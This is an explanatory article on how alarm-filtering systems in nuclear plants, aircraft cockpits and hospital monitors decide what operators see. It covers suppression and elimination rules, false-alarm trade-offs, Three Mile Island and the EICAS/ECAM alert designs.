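# How automated systems decide what operators see in nuclear, aviation and medical control rooms

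## What it means for a machine to choose what an operator sees

Information filtering in a control room is any automatic decision about which signals reach the operator, when they arrive and how prominently they appear. Nuclear plants, aircraft and hospitals all rely on it because their sensors produce far more signals than operators can read. "Control room" here also covers cockpits, air traffic facilities, hospitals' central monitoring rooms and the consoles of treatment machines. Engineers wrote the early filters as fixed rules. Some later filters derive their rules from past data, and the newest use language models to write summaries for the operator.

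When an operator starts a large pump, the pressure at its outlet takes a moment to build up, so an alarm that responded only to outlet pressure would sound at every start. EPRI's *Alarm Processing Methods* (2003), a guide for nuclear plants from the US electricity industry's research institute, lists logic that prevents this by blocking the low-pressure alarm for a preset time after the pump receives its start signal. Usually the operator doesn't need an alarm during that time. But if the pump has failed to start, the pressure reading looks the same, and this alarm reveals the failure only when the delay ends. Whoever set the delay judged, perhaps years earlier, that nobody would need to know sooner.

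### From the sensor to the operator

An alarm begins as a measurement, such as a sensor's reading of the pressure in a pipe. Electronics may first smooth out noise and slow drift, and check the sensor against others that measure the same thing so that one broken instrument does not raise an alarm by itself. The system then compares the value with a limit, called a setpoint. If the value has crossed the setpoint, an alarm condition exists, but the system may still not report it to the operator.

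The next step is filtering in the narrow sense. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Effects of Alarm Display, Processing, and Availability on Crew Performance*, a simulator study from 2000, sorts the rules for this step into four classes. Some rules remove alarms that are irrelevant in the plant's current mode, such as a low-pressure alarm during startup, when low pressure is expected. Others remove redundant alarms. If a pump has tripped (shut itself off), the display shows "pump trip" and leaves out the alarm for the low flow that results. A third class removes minor alarms during a serious event. The last class adds alarms, for instance when the control rods fail to drop fully into the reactor within the prescribed time after an emergency shutdown.

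Any alarm the system does not filter out appears as a lit tile on a panel, a line in a message list, or a flashing symbol on a plant diagram. The operator then has to judge whether the alarm is true and what it means, and normally checks other instruments before acting on it.

People make choices at every one of these steps, including steps that nobody would call filtering, such as choosing setpoints. According to EPRI, engineers defined most nuclear alarms on the assumption that "normal" means steady running at full power. The panel is dark while the plant stays in that state, but when the reactor trips, the whole plant leaves it at once. At one plant, about 125 alarms, a third of those on the panels, came on in the ten minutes after an uncomplicated trip. At another, a transformer failed, the plant lost its outside power supply, and the alarm system recorded 1,364 events in ten to twelve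 minutes, or about two per second, counting both new alarms and alarms that cleared.

Nobody reads alarms at that rate. EPRI reports that operators often ignore the alarms early in such an upset, silence the horns and work from their emergency procedures and other instruments. When a panel has no filter, operators therefore do the filtering themselves by not looking, and they have no way of knowing which of the ignored alarms mattered.

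### Four ways to hold back or rank a signal

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission notes that engineers often use "filtering" and "suppression" interchangeably, but the difference matters to operators because it determines whether they can bring back a hidden signal.

*Elimination* removes a signal so that the operator cannot retrieve it. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes simulator tests from the 1980s in which a filter removed about half of the alarms and gave crews no way to retrieve them. Elimination leaves operators with the fewest distractions, but it also requires the most from the designer, who must be certain that the logic will work properly in every possible plant condition.

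*Suppression* hides a signal from the main display but lets the operator retrieve it. For example, a steam generator, the vessel in which heat from the reactor boils water, may have one alarm for a high water level and another for a very high one. Once the very-high alarm has gone off, the high alarm adds nothing, so the display moves it to a list that the operator can open. Opening the list takes time at a busy moment, and the operator must first suspect that it contains something useful.

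*Prioritisation* shows every signal and ranks it. Cockpits work largely this way. The FAA's *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022), the US aviation regulator's rule for alerts on large aeroplanes, sets three ranks. A warning, in red, requires the crew to notice and respond immediately. A caution, in amber or yellow, requires them to notice immediately and respond afterwards. An advisory requires them to notice and perhaps respond later. Because every signal is still shown, the crew has to pick out the red ones. EPRI points out a further difficulty in nuclear plants, where designers usually fix the priorities in advance even though an alarm's real urgency depends on what else is happening.

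*Inhibition* holds an alert back during a set phase or condition. The pump start is one example, and take-off is another. A pilot in the online forum thread *B737NG engine fire just below V1* quotes the Boeing 757 manual on fires detected just as the aircraft leaves the ground. The fire bell and the master warning lights stay off from the moment the nose lifts until the aircraft reaches 400 feet or 20 seconds have passed, whichever comes first, but a text message appears. If the fire warning still holds when the period ends, the bell and lights come on immediately. The crew can read about the fire the whole time, so the inhibit changes how strongly the alert draws their attention.

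A forum quotation is weaker evidence than Boeing's own document would be, but the reasoning matches official guidance. The FAA's *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010) recommends inhibiting an alert when it could create a hazard by distracting the crew or prompting them to respond, when it gives them no information they need, or when another message can replace it. For example, a single "engine shutdown" message can replace separate ones about the generator, its drive, the hydraulic pump and the bleed air. (The FAA uses "suppress" to mean silencing an alert that has already appeared.) According to the A320 manual, as quoted in a reply to Flex in *A320 cabin crew call to cockpit*, the screen shows the memo "T.O. INHIBIT" during take-off, so the pilots at least know that the computer is holding back some alerts.

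### Misses and false alarms

Any alarm limit can produce a miss, when a real event sets off no alarm, or a false alarm, when an alarm goes off without a real event. For a given detector, reducing one of these errors increases the other.

When readings from healthy and faulty equipment overlap, no alarm limit eliminates both false alarms and missed faults. Suppose a healthy pump gives pressure readings that are normally distributed around 100 with a standard deviation of 5, and a certain fault lowers the average to 85 without changing the spread. A reading of 93 could then come from a healthy or a faulty pump. If the alarm sounds below 95, it catches about 98% of the faulty readings but also goes off on 16% of the healthy ones. Lowering the limit to 90 cuts false alarms to about 2% of healthy readings, but the alarm then misses 16% of the faulty ones.

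The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes this in terms of signal detection theory. The *criterion* is how much evidence the detector needs before it raises an alarm, which here is set by the limit. *Sensitivity* is how well the detector can tell a real disturbance from ordinary fluctuation. The operator is a second detector behind the machine, with a separate criterion and sensitivity. Moving the criterion reduces one error but increases the other, whereas better sensitivity can reduce both. Averaging four independent readings would halve the gauge's scatter, and with a limit of 92.5 the rate of each error would then be only about 0.1%.

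The drawback is the wait for four readings. Real alarm systems involve the same trade-off. In data from three plant simulators, EPRI found that a five-second delay would in most cases stop the alarms that flickered on and off around their limits, but it cautions that any delay must still leave operators enough time to act.

When dangerous events are rare, even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a bedside monitor checks a patient once a minute, catches 99% of dangerous events and gives a false alarm in 2% of quiet minutes. If a dangerous event occurs in one minute out of 1,000, there are 100 events in 100,000 minutes (about ten weeks), and the monitor catches 99 of them. It also gives false alarms in 2% of the 99,900 quiet minutes, or 1,998 times. The nurse therefore hears 2,097 alarms, of which 99 are real. The share of alarms that report a real event, called the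 *positive predictive value*, is about 4.7%, or roughly one in 21.

In symbols, if h is the share of events the monitor catches, f the share of quiet intervals with a false alarm, and p the share of intervals that contain an event:

positive predictive value = hp / (hp + f(1 − p))

Catching more events would hardly raise the share of alarms that are real. A monitor that missed nothing would reach 4.8%. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.1%. The share depends as much on the patient as on the monitor. If an event occurred in one minute out of ten, the same monitor would be right 85% of the time it sounded.

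A nurse who has learned that 20 of every 21 alarms mean nothing will tend to respond slowly or not at all. Because of this alarm fatigue, a detector set to catch every event can cause staff to miss real ones. The FAA likewise warns that frequent false or unnecessary alerts reduce a flight crew's confidence in the system, and that the crew may then ignore a real alert. Vertical's *FAA notice returns attention to TAWS nuisance alerts* describes how pilots at the US carrier Hageland routinely disabled a terrain warning system that kept giving unwanted alerts. US accident investigators concluded that the crew of one flight had probably disabled theirs before the aircraft flew into the ground without a warning.

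Better sensors would fix only some of this. The pump alarm at start-up is accurate, since the pressure is low, but it is a nuisance alarm, meaning one that calls for no action whether or not it is accurate. Removing it requires taking account of what the pump is doing at the time.

### What counts as necessary

Counting alarms, or even correct alarms, does not show whether the operator understands the plant. Human-factors researchers call that understanding *situation awareness* and usually divide it into three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means, and anticipating what comes next. For example, an operator perceives that a pump's outlet pressure is low, understands that the pump is delivering no water, and anticipates that the level in the vessel it feeds will fall.

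A filter acts directly on perception and may help or hinder the other two levels. Fewer alarms leave more time to think, but the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission warns that operators may use an alarm that engineers consider redundant to confirm that another alarm is true. An operator can also lose track of the system because a machine has been doing the work. Researchers have studied this "out of the loop" state in experiments.

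The US cockpit rule contains both sides of the problem. The FAA requires alerts to give the crew the information they need to identify an abnormal condition and decide what to do about it. That is a floor, a minimum that must always get through. The FAA also requires designers to prevent any alert that is "inappropriate or unnecessary", which is a ceiling on what may appear. Nuclear regulation has a floor of its own, the minimum inventory of alarms, displays and controls. ("Minimum necessary" in US health privacy law is a different idea, about who may access patient records and how much of them.)

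A ceiling is much easier to check than a floor, because anyone can count alarms. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission cites a survey in which the typical goal of alarm processing was to cut the number of alarms by 50%, and it argues that the field needed a measure that accounted for operator performance. A ceiling alone is inadequate because a blank screen would satisfy it, and a floor alone is no better because someone once judged each of those 1,364 events worth announcing.

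Engineers make most of the decisions about what operators need to see, long before an event occurs. Vendors make some through default settings, and the crew makes a few, as when pilots inhibit a landing alert because they plan to use an unusual flap setting. The FAA expects manufacturers to document analyses and tests showing that delayed or inhibited alerts do not harm safety. But people can test only the conditions they have thought of, and the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission says that designers cannot anticipate every disturbance.

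EPRI offers a partial solution. An engineer can build an alarm filter from events, by simulating a reactor trip, marking the alarms nobody needs and suppressing them at the next trip. Or the engineer can base the filter on the physical state of the equipment. A stopped pump produces no pressure, so a low-pressure alarm is uninformative whenever the pump is off, regardless of why it stopped. Filters based on equipment state take more effort to build, but they also work in events that nobody rehearsed.

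EPRI concedes that logic which blocks an alarm completely may mask it in an unforeseen situation where it needs attention. If the pump stops when it should be running, for example, the same logic silences the low-pressure alarm, and the operator has to learn of the failure from some other signal.

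## Three Mile Island and the first alarm filters in nuclear control rooms

Control rooms built in the 1970s had very little logic that could block an alarm. Each monitored condition generally had its own tile, a small labelled window on a panel, lit from behind by a lamp. When a reading crossed its setpoint, the tile flashed and a horn sounded, regardless of what else was happening in the plant. Operators with years of experience at the panel knew where each tile was and could often recognise a disturbance from the pattern of lights. Adding an alarm was also easy, because it needed only a new tile and nobody had to work out how it related to the old ones.

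Surveys of these control rooms, compiled by the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, repeatedly found the same faults. There were too many alarms, and too many false ones. Tiles showing normal status were mixed with tiles signaling trouble. Related alarms were scattered across the panel, some out of the operators' sight, and one horn could drown out another. A crew can cope with most of these faults when alarms arrive one at a time.

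### What the panel showed in 1979

Unit 2 at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, was a pressurised-water reactor. In this design, pumps push water through the reactor core at a pressure high enough to keep it from boiling, and the hot water then heats a separate supply of water in the steam generators. A tank called the pressuriser, with water at the bottom and steam at the top, controls the pressure. If the pressure climbs too high, a relief valve on top of the tank opens and releases steam.

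Early on 28 March 1979 the pumps feeding the steam generators stopped. The steam generators carried away less heat, the pressure in the reactor rose, and the relief valve opened as designed. The reactor then shut itself down and the pressure fell, but the valve stuck open. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, chaired by John Kemeny, the reactor lost cooling water through the valve for more than two hours.

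The control room's indicator light for the valve showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close, because nothing connected the light to the valve's actual position. The operators took the light to mean that the valve had shut. Other instruments pointed to a leak, but the operators did not act on them.

The operators also misread the water level. The reactor was running short of water, but the gauge on the pressuriser showed a high level. With a valve open at the top of the pressuriser and steam forming elsewhere in the system, water moved up into the tank even as the total fell. Emergency pumps had started automatically and were forcing water into the reactor at 1,000 gallons a minute. The operators had been trained to fear a system completely full of water, with no steam left to cushion changes in pressure, so they cut the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute. The core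 was uncovered for long periods and was severely damaged. The commission concluded that the core would have survived despite the open valve if the operators had left the emergency pumps alone.

The operators faced a control panel that the President's Commission described as huge, with hundreds of alarms. More than 100 of them went off in the first few minutes, and the crew had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. A second inquiry, led by the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin for the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), found that the alarms were of little use that morning because so many were flashing in almost random positions. According to the NRC, some important alarms were outside the operators' direct view and sounded the same as minor ones. The operators said that the buzzing and flashing made their work harder. They could stop it with a single button, but that button silenced every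 horn and stopped every tile from flashing. Because flashing marked new alarms, the operators then lost track of which alarms were new.

The plant computer also printed each alarm on paper, in order of arrival. According to the President's Commission, the printer ran more than an hour behind events, so the operators could not use it to follow what was happening. At one point the printer jammed and the computer lost some of the record. Even at four seconds a line, a printer would take about 91 minutes to print the 1,364 alarm events of the transformer failure described earlier, and a vital alarm near the end would print only after all the alarms before it.

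### Too many signals and a missing fact

The operators at Three Mile Island had far more signals than they could use, but they also lacked a fact they needed, the position of one valve. Accounts of the accident often focus on the first problem, which called for showing operators fewer signals. The second called for giving them more information. A filter can only select among the signals that a plant already produces, so even a perfect one would have reduced the alarms but left the crew with the same misleading light.

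Several other instruments failed the crew in a similar way. The President's Commission found that some went off their scales because they were not designed for accident conditions, and that some key indicators were on the back of the control panel. The reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, had installed a data recorder for the plant's start-up and never removed it. During the accident it stored a large amount of information, which investigators later found very useful.

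Besides the control panel, the commission faulted training, management, the regulator and the plant's written procedures. The procedure for a relief valve stuck open did not state that a loss-of-coolant accident would follow unless operators closed the block valve, a second valve in the same line. In September 1977 the same type of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant, which also had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. As at Three Mile Island, the pressuriser level rose while the pressure fell, and the operators wrongly interfered with the emergency water. Nothing serious followed, because Davis-Besse was running at only 9% of full power and somebody closed the block valve after about 20 minutes. The manufacturer and the regulator both investigated, but neither told other plants what operators should do.

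While designing the plant, the firm Burns and Roe had recognised that too many alarms could be dangerous, but it never resolved the problem. After an incident in April 1978, an operator complained to his superiors about the control room, but the utility changed nothing.

### Displays that must always be there

The industry first responded by improving its existing panels with clearer labels and better grouping. According to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, operators still found the improved panels difficult to use during upsets. Better grouping makes each alarm easier to find but doesn't reduce the number that go off.

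US regulators also required plants to install a *safety parameter display system*, which brings together the few measurements a crew needs to judge whether the reactor is safe. It is organised around *critical safety functions*, the things that must keep working whatever has broken. The regulators' list covers control of the nuclear reaction, cooling of the core, the integrity of the reactor's cooling system, control of radioactivity and conditions in the containment building. The display starts from these functions, whereas a tile panel starts from components and leaves the operator to work out the combined effect of their failures.

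A display of this kind can calculate something that no single gauge shows. Water at 300 °C and a pressure of 150 bar is about 42 °C below its boiling point. If the pressure drops to 80 bar, the boiling point falls to about 295 °C and the same water starts to boil, although its temperature has not changed. The pressure gauge shows a fall and the thermometer shows nothing new. A display that subtracts the actual temperature from the boiling point shows the margin disappearing. An operator at Three Mile Island who saw that would have had a strong reason to leave the emergency pumps running, even without knowing about the valve. (Later designers took the idea further, with displays of the physical constraints on a whole plant.)

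The safety display adds information without removing any, so it does not reduce an alarm flood. It also depends on the plant's sensors, and a calculation based on an instrument that has gone off its scale is worthless. US rules now address the relief valve problem more directly by requiring control rooms to show whether such valves are actually open or closed.

That change is bigger than it sounds, because a signal to close a valve originates in or near the control room, whereas the valve's position has to be measured at the valve, inside the containment building. An estimate in NRC's *Task I.D*, the regulator's programme on control-room design, gives a sense of the costs in this kind of work: $10,000 for control-room alarms and indications, $100,000 for a logic panel and $300,000 for the electrical penetrations that carry cables through the containment wall. The light is cheap by comparison,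 so it is tempting to connect it to the nearest signal.

Computer screens later created a different problem. They can show almost anything, but most of it is on pages that nobody has opened, whereas a tile panel shows everything all the time. US regulators therefore require control rooms of newer designs to provide a *minimum inventory* of alarms, displays and controls. Designers compile it by going through the emergency procedures step by step and listing the reading, alarm or control that each step needs. They add whatever the crew needs to bring the plant to a safe condition and to carry out the human actions that a risk analysis has found to be important.

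Any gap in the procedures carries over into this minimum inventory. The procedure for a stuck relief valve at Three Mile Island did not explain what an open valve meant if the block valve was also open. An inventory drawn from that procedure alone could have left out the same fact. The risk analysis is a partial safeguard because it starts from accidents and does not depend on how well the procedures are written.

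### Nine rules for processing alarms

Operators still faced floods of alarms. In the early 1980s the Halden Reactor Project, an international research programme in Norway, built a system called HALO (Handling Alarms with Logic). Mitsubishi developed another in Japan, the Dynamic Priorities Alarm System. Both used rules that engineers had written in advance from their knowledge of the plant.

Most such rules fall into a few types. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission groups nine techniques into the four classes described earlier, which it calls nuisance, redundant, significance and generation processing. This table is worded for systems that suppress alarms, but the same logic can also eliminate them or lower their priority.

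| Class | Technique | What the rule does |
|---|---|---|
| Nuisance | Status-alarm separation | Moves messages that need no action, such as "pump running", away from the alarms |
| Nuisance | Plant mode | Hides alarms that have no meaning in the plant's current mode, such as start-up |
| Redundant | Multiple setpoints | Hides "level high" once "level very high" is active |
| Redundant | State | Hides alarms that always accompany a well-defined situation, such as a stopped pump |
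| Redundant | Cause and effect | Shows the cause and hides its consequences |
| Significance | Relative significance | Hides minor alarms during a serious event |
| Generation | Hierarchy | Combines alarms from several components into one about a system or function |
| Generation | Event recognition | Matches the pattern of alarms to a known event and names the likely cause |
| Generation | Missing or unexpected events | Raises an alarm when something that should have happened has not |

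The state and cause-and-effect rules look alike and often hide the same alarms, but they differ in what the engineer has to know. A state rule depends only on the condition of one piece of equipment, such as whether a pump is running. A cause-and-effect rule follows a disturbance from one part of the plant to another, so the engineer has to be right about how the parts are connected.

Generation rules add alarms to a system that already has too many, but they are the only class that addresses the other half of the problem at Three Mile Island. Suppose a sensor measures the temperature in the pipe downstream of a relief valve. If the control system ordered the valve shut some time ago and the pipe is still hot, a rule could display "relief valve may be open". The crew would no longer have to notice a contradiction between two instruments on different parts of a panel. This works only if an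 engineer has anticipated the contradiction and the plant has the sensor.

To check an alarm before acting on it, operators need some idea of how the system produced it. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission warns that a system that combines several kinds of processing may become too complex for people who have to make quick decisions from it. An operator looking at a short list of alarms would then have to wonder whether little was wrong or a rule had removed alarms that showed a problem.

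### Ten alarms, one rule at a time

In an invented example, a plant is running on a single main feedwater pump, which supplies water to a steam generator, when the pump trips. An auxiliary pump should start automatically and take over. Within a minute, ten messages reach the alarm system.

| Seconds after the pump trip | Message |
|---|---|
| 0 | Main feedwater pump tripped |
| 1 | Main feedwater pump outlet pressure low |
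| 3 | Main feedwater flow low |
| 20 | Steam generator level low |
| 35 | Steam generator level very low |
| 36 | Reactor tripped |
| 38 | Electrical output low |
| 40 | Auxiliary feedwater pump running |
| 55 | Auxiliary feedwater flow low |
| 60 | Turbine-hall drain tank level high |

Status separation moves "auxiliary feedwater pump running" to a separate display, since a backup pump that has started as designed calls for no action, and this leaves nine alarms. The plant-mode rule hides the alarm for low electrical output, which is normal once the reactor has shut down. The multiple-setpoint rule hides "steam generator level low" because the level is now very low, which leaves seven alarms.

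The state rule then hides the low outlet pressure alarm for a pump that is not running. The cause-and-effect rule hides the low main feedwater flow alarm because the pump trip explains it. The relative-significance rule hides the drain tank alarm, which can wait until operators have dealt with the reactor.

After filtering, four of the ten alarms remain: the main pump has tripped, the steam generator level is very low, the reactor has tripped, and auxiliary feedwater flow is low. The last one needs immediate attention. The backup pump is running, but its water is not reaching the steam generator, perhaps because somebody left a valve closed. On the unfiltered display, this alarm was the ninth message and looked much like the third.

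The generation rules now add to the list. Event recognition produces "probable loss of main feedwater". The hierarchy rule combines the two flow readings into "no feedwater reaching steam generator", which is what the crew most needs to know. The rule for missing events checks whether all the control rods dropped into the core and adds nothing because they did. The operator sees six lines, including two conclusions that he or she would otherwise have had to reach alone.

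Even in this simple case, the engineer had to judge which consequences mattered in their own right and should stay on the display, because the rule itself gave no basis for choosing. The pump trip also caused the very low water level, which caused the reactor trip. A rule that hid every consequence would hide both, and the display would no longer show that the reactor had shut down.

If the engineer writes the cause-and-effect rule slightly too broadly, as "if the main feedwater pump has tripped, hide low feedwater flow," the software hides both flow alarms. The operator sees that the pump has tripped, the steam generator level is very low and the reactor has tripped, all of which are expected after a loss of feedwater. The status display shows that the auxiliary pump is running. The operator could reasonably conclude that the backup has taken over, but the steam generator is boiling dry.

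The "pump running" message is then misleading in the same way as the valve light at Three Mile Island. It is accurate about the motor, but the operator takes it to mean that water is flowing. In the Three Mile Island accident, the emergency feedwater pumps ran for the first eight minutes while closed valves kept the water from reaching the steam generators.

The faulty filter removes seven of the ten messages and the correct filter removes six, so the faulty filter would score better against a target set as a percentage of alarms removed.

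Some design choices limit the damage. If the system suppresses the alarm, the crew can still find it in a list, but if the system eliminates it, they have only the flow gauge. If the hierarchy rule uses the raw measurements, it still produces "no feedwater reaching steam generator" after the faulty rule has hidden the flow alarm, but if it uses only the alarms left after filtering, this message disappears too.

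A rule can also fail because it relies on a command instead of a measurement. Suppose the plant-mode rule switches to "shut down" as soon as the protection system orders a reactor trip. If some of the control rods stick and the reactor doesn't shut down, the system would still begin to hide alarms that are irrelevant only after a shutdown. Basing the mode on measured reactor power avoids this problem.

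EPRI describes a more cautious method that highlights unusual alarms without hiding any others. Its engineers compared the alarm records of three reactor trips at one site and collected the alarms that occurred in at least two of them. Operators can expect this core set after any trip, and the display highlights any alarm outside it. The comparison can also reveal when an alarm in the core set has failed to appear. In the invented plant, low auxiliary flow would stand out unless it had also occurred in earlier trips. However, if a fault occurred in two of the three recorded trips, its alarm would join the core set and look normal from then on.

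### Tiles, lists and diagrams in digital control rooms

Once an alarm has passed the rules, a digital control room can show it in several places, though designers did not originally intend this. For a while, a screen that lists alarms as lines of text seemed a natural replacement for a wall of tiles. It takes up much less space, since only active alarms appear, and it can give details that a tile cannot, such as the time, the limit and the current reading.

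A 1985 survey summarised by the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission found that operators in North American plants with both alarm screens and conventional tiles used the screens in normal running, when few alarms were active, and the tiles during upsets. It also found a growing trend back towards tiles in Canadian plants, which had made message lists a primary alarm display. Studies in 1993 still identified floods of messages on screens as a significant problem at Canadian plants. In Japan, designers of an advanced pressurised-water plant began with screens alone and added a conventional alarm panel after experienced operators had tried the design in simulated upsets.

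Operators have to read a list of alarms one by one, but they can take in a pattern on a fixed display at a glance. However, an advanced plant may have many thousands of possible alarms, and a fixed display with a tile for each would recreate the wall of flashing lights. Alarms can also be built into a diagram of the plant. The symbol for a pump, for example, changes colour or flashes, and the operator can see which pipes and tanks it serves. But operators can't see an alarm on a page of the diagram that nobody has opened.

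Designers usually combine all three, as in the alarm system at Halden's research simulator in Norway, which the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission described in 2000. Its overview screens have ten small windows for major systems and functions, such as the turbine and the containment. Each window has a short alarm list and symbols for key alarms in fixed positions. More detailed diagrams, which operators also use to control the plant, include alarms too. Separate lists, which operators can sort in various ways, give the full messages. Each message gives the time, the component, the fault, its consequence, the current value, the limit and a code that leads the operator to the right diagram.

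Alarms are coloured by priority, with magenta for critical safety functions, red for first priority and yellow for second. The sound for a second-priority alarm stops by itself, while the sound for a first-priority alarm continues until an operator silences it. Operators can acknowledge alarms singly or in groups, but only those currently on the screen. That restriction makes sense after Three Mile Island, where operators had a single button for acknowledging alarms. One version of HALO, the earlier Halden system, was stricter and made operators open the diagram a flashing alarm belonged to before they could accept it on the overview.

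The Halden system can also suppress an alarm to two degrees. It can remove the alarm from the overview but leave it on the diagram, or remove it from both and keep it in a supplementary list. In the invented sequence, the milder form would suit the alarm for high drain tank level, because an engineer looking at the turbine hall would still want to see it. "Steam generator level low" could go to the list, since the more serious alarm has replaced it.

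Mitsubishi's system instead ranked alarms without hiding them. Each tile could light up in one of three colours: red for a failure that needed the operator's action, yellow for a condition that required automatic systems to start, and green for plain status. The rules about mode, setpoints, and cause and effect reduced the number of red tiles, while the tiles stayed where the operators expected them.

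EPRI reported in 2003 that very few of the many alarm-processing schemes had reached operating US plants. Most plants still had conventional tile systems with little capacity for logic, and utilities hesitated over the time and money needed to review every alarm. By then, utilities were adding digital equipment beside the old panels, which made processing far easier. It also made new alarms very easy to create, and their number tended to grow.

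### What US guidance says about hidden alarms

When a US plant builds or changes a control room, the regulator's staff review the design against *NUREG-0700*, a set of human-factors guidelines. The guidelines cover most of the techniques in the first table, with separate entries for time delays, separating status messages from alarms, plant mode and logical consequences. Under one entry, operators should be able to understand the results of alarm processing. Others cover fixed displays and showing all high-priority alarms at once.

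*NUREG-0700* lets designers suppress an alarm if operators can still get at the information, but eliminate one only if it has no operational significance to the crew at the time. An alarm has operational significance if the crew might use it to confirm a diagnosis or follow a procedure. The 2020 revision keeps this distinction between suppression and elimination. Operators in the 2000 simulator study likewise were content to have alarms moved out of sight but did not want to lose them altogether.

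That study was also a limited test of the guidelines. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's researchers designed the alarm systems to follow *NUREG-0700* and included no deliberately poor designs. The study could therefore show that crews performed well with systems that met the guidelines, but not that they would have done worse with systems that did not.

In the invented plant, the guidelines would rule out eliminating the low auxiliary flow alarm, because the crew needs it to respond. Suppressing the alarm is harder to rule out, because a design that moved it to a supplementary list would still meet the access requirement. The operators would have to open that list to see the alarm, and with three expected alarms and a running pump, they would have no reason to look.

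## How airliner cockpits came to show only what needs action

Alerts multiplied in airliners much as alarms did in nuclear control rooms. The Boeing 707 had 188 alerting signals and the later, much larger 747 had 455, according to the FAA's *Aircraft Alerting Systems Standardization Study* (1981), which Boeing, Lockheed and McDonnell Douglas carried out together. The number of signals also rose from 172 on the DC-8 to 418 on the DC-10.

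Size explains part of the increase, since a bigger aircraft has more pumps and generators to monitor. Boeing's engineers gave other reasons in the FAA's *Aircraft Alerting Systems Criteria Study* (1977). Regulators had added requirements, and manufacturers had replaced simple, heavy mechanisms with lighter, more complicated ones. On the DC-10, an electronic system connected with the wing flaps replaced a mechanical one, which saved weight but added two indicator lights. Manufacturers also differed in what they thought pilots should know. The designers of the British BAC One-Eleven seem to have given pilots just enough information to fly the aircraft. The 737 and DC-9 showed more detail, so that crews could try to fix faults in flight and keep better records for the mechanics.

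Older narrow-bodied jets used 9 to 15 different warning sounds, and the wide-bodied ones used 14 to 17. Most pilots told researchers they could accept four sounds but would prefer one. Even the most proficient doubted they could quickly interpret the rarer sounds under stress, partly because some meant one thing during take-off and another in flight.

The 1977 FAA study also reports 270 problems with warning systems from a survey of 46 airlines. It counts 146 "false positive" warnings and 36 "false negative" ones, but defines a false positive as a failure to warn, the reverse of the usual meaning. It is therefore unclear from these figures whether missed or unwanted alerts were the more common complaint.

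### The flight engineer leaves

Many large jets of the period carried a third crew member, the flight engineer, who sat behind the pilots at a panel of gauges and switches for fuel, electricity, hydraulics and cabin pressure. The engineer watched the panel and told the captain only what mattered.

Boeing designed the 737 and the 747 in the same years. It automated the 737's systems enough for two pilots to manage them, but kept a flight engineer on the 747 and made its cockpit similar to the 707's so that senior 707 crews could change over easily. The 1977 FAA study found that the 747, with twice as many engines as the 737, had substantially more than twice as many alerts.

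In August 1980 the FAA approved the DC-9-80, a new McDonnell Douglas jet, for a crew of two. The pilots' union wanted crews of three in new jetliners, and only an agreement to set up a presidential panel averted a strike in March 1981. President Reagan asked the panel, the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement (1981), to consider the planned Boeing 757 and 767 as well.

In its report that July, the panel concluded that two people could fly the DC-9-80 safely without a third, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)*. Aviation Week (1981) reported the same conclusion for future aircraft designed for two pilots. Until that year, United Airlines had flown even its 737s with three people. The 757 also nearly kept its third crew seat, according to Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner*.

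After the flight engineer had gone, either the pilots had to scan the system gauges while flying, or the aircraft had to monitor its own systems and alert them when something went wrong. *Alerts and Cues on the Flight Deck* (Berman, Kochan and colleagues, 2017), a NASA study of five airliner types, describes how current 737s do this. Small lights just below the windscreen are labelled with the names of systems. If "FLT CONT" lights up, the pilots look up at the flight-control section of the overhead panel, where another light identifies the fault. The overhead panel is outside their normal field of view, so without the first light they might not notice the second.

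### No light means normal

That arrangement works best if the panels are otherwise dark. In a "dark cockpit", no light comes on and no alert sounds while everything is working normally, so any light is a reason to look. The 1981 FAA study called this a "quiet, dark cockpit", with no alert unless the aircraft's safety or operability requires one.

Suppose a panel covers 40 systems, each with a green light that stays on while the system works. To find a failure, the pilot has to notice that one of the 40 lights has gone out. On a dark panel, the same failure turns on one amber light. But the 1977 study found a trend towards more green lights for safe or working conditions.

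But if the bulb in an amber fault light burns out, a failed system looks healthy, whereas a burned-out green light makes a working system appear to have failed, so the pilot investigates. Testing the lamps before departure finds dead bulbs, but it does not show whether the sensors that trigger them work.

Some faults last for the whole flight, and a message that the crew has already dealt with becomes clutter. The 1981 study recommended letting pilots move such messages into a memory and recall them later, which is suppression in the sense used here. It also recommended always keeping warnings on the display and showing a visible sign when the memory contained messages. Pilots of Bombardier's CRJ700 regional jet can similarly clear the list of amber messages, and "MSGS" then appears in its place.

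### How EICAS and ECAM turn a fault into a message

Boeing's engine indication and crew alerting system (EICAS) and Airbus's electronic centralised aircraft monitor (ECAM) took over much of the monitoring that flight engineers used to do. Both show faults as written messages on screens between the pilots. Berman and colleagues describe the versions on the Boeing 777 and the Airbus A320.

A computer checks data from each system's sensors for signs of a fault. It can withhold or withdraw an alert if it classifies the data as unreliable. This prevents some false alerts, but a bad sensor can also keep a real fault off the screen.

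The computer then groups related faults. Berman and colleagues call the single engine message described earlier an *umbrella message*, meaning one that replaces several messages that share a cause. A *collector message* groups faults that have no common cause, such as "DOORS" when several doors are open. US guidance recommends collector messages when a combination of faults needs its own procedure. For example, losing two hydraulic systems requires different steps from losing one, and a crew that saw two separate messages might start the wrong checklist.

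Each message also has an urgency level, which determines its colour and whether a sound accompanies it. The two manufacturers use similar levels but leave different amounts of work to the pilots.

| | Airbus A320 (ECAM) | Boeing 777 (EICAS) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest level | Red, repeating chime | Red |
| Middle level | Amber, single chime | Amber |
| Lowest level | Amber, no sound | Amber, indented |
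| Order of messages | By severity, which the manufacturer ranked in advance | By level, with the newest first within each level |
| Checklist | Appears with the alert | Opens when a pilot presses a button |
| Completed checklist items | Disappear | Turn green and stay on the screen |
| Diagram of the affected system | Appears automatically | Opens when a pilot selects it |

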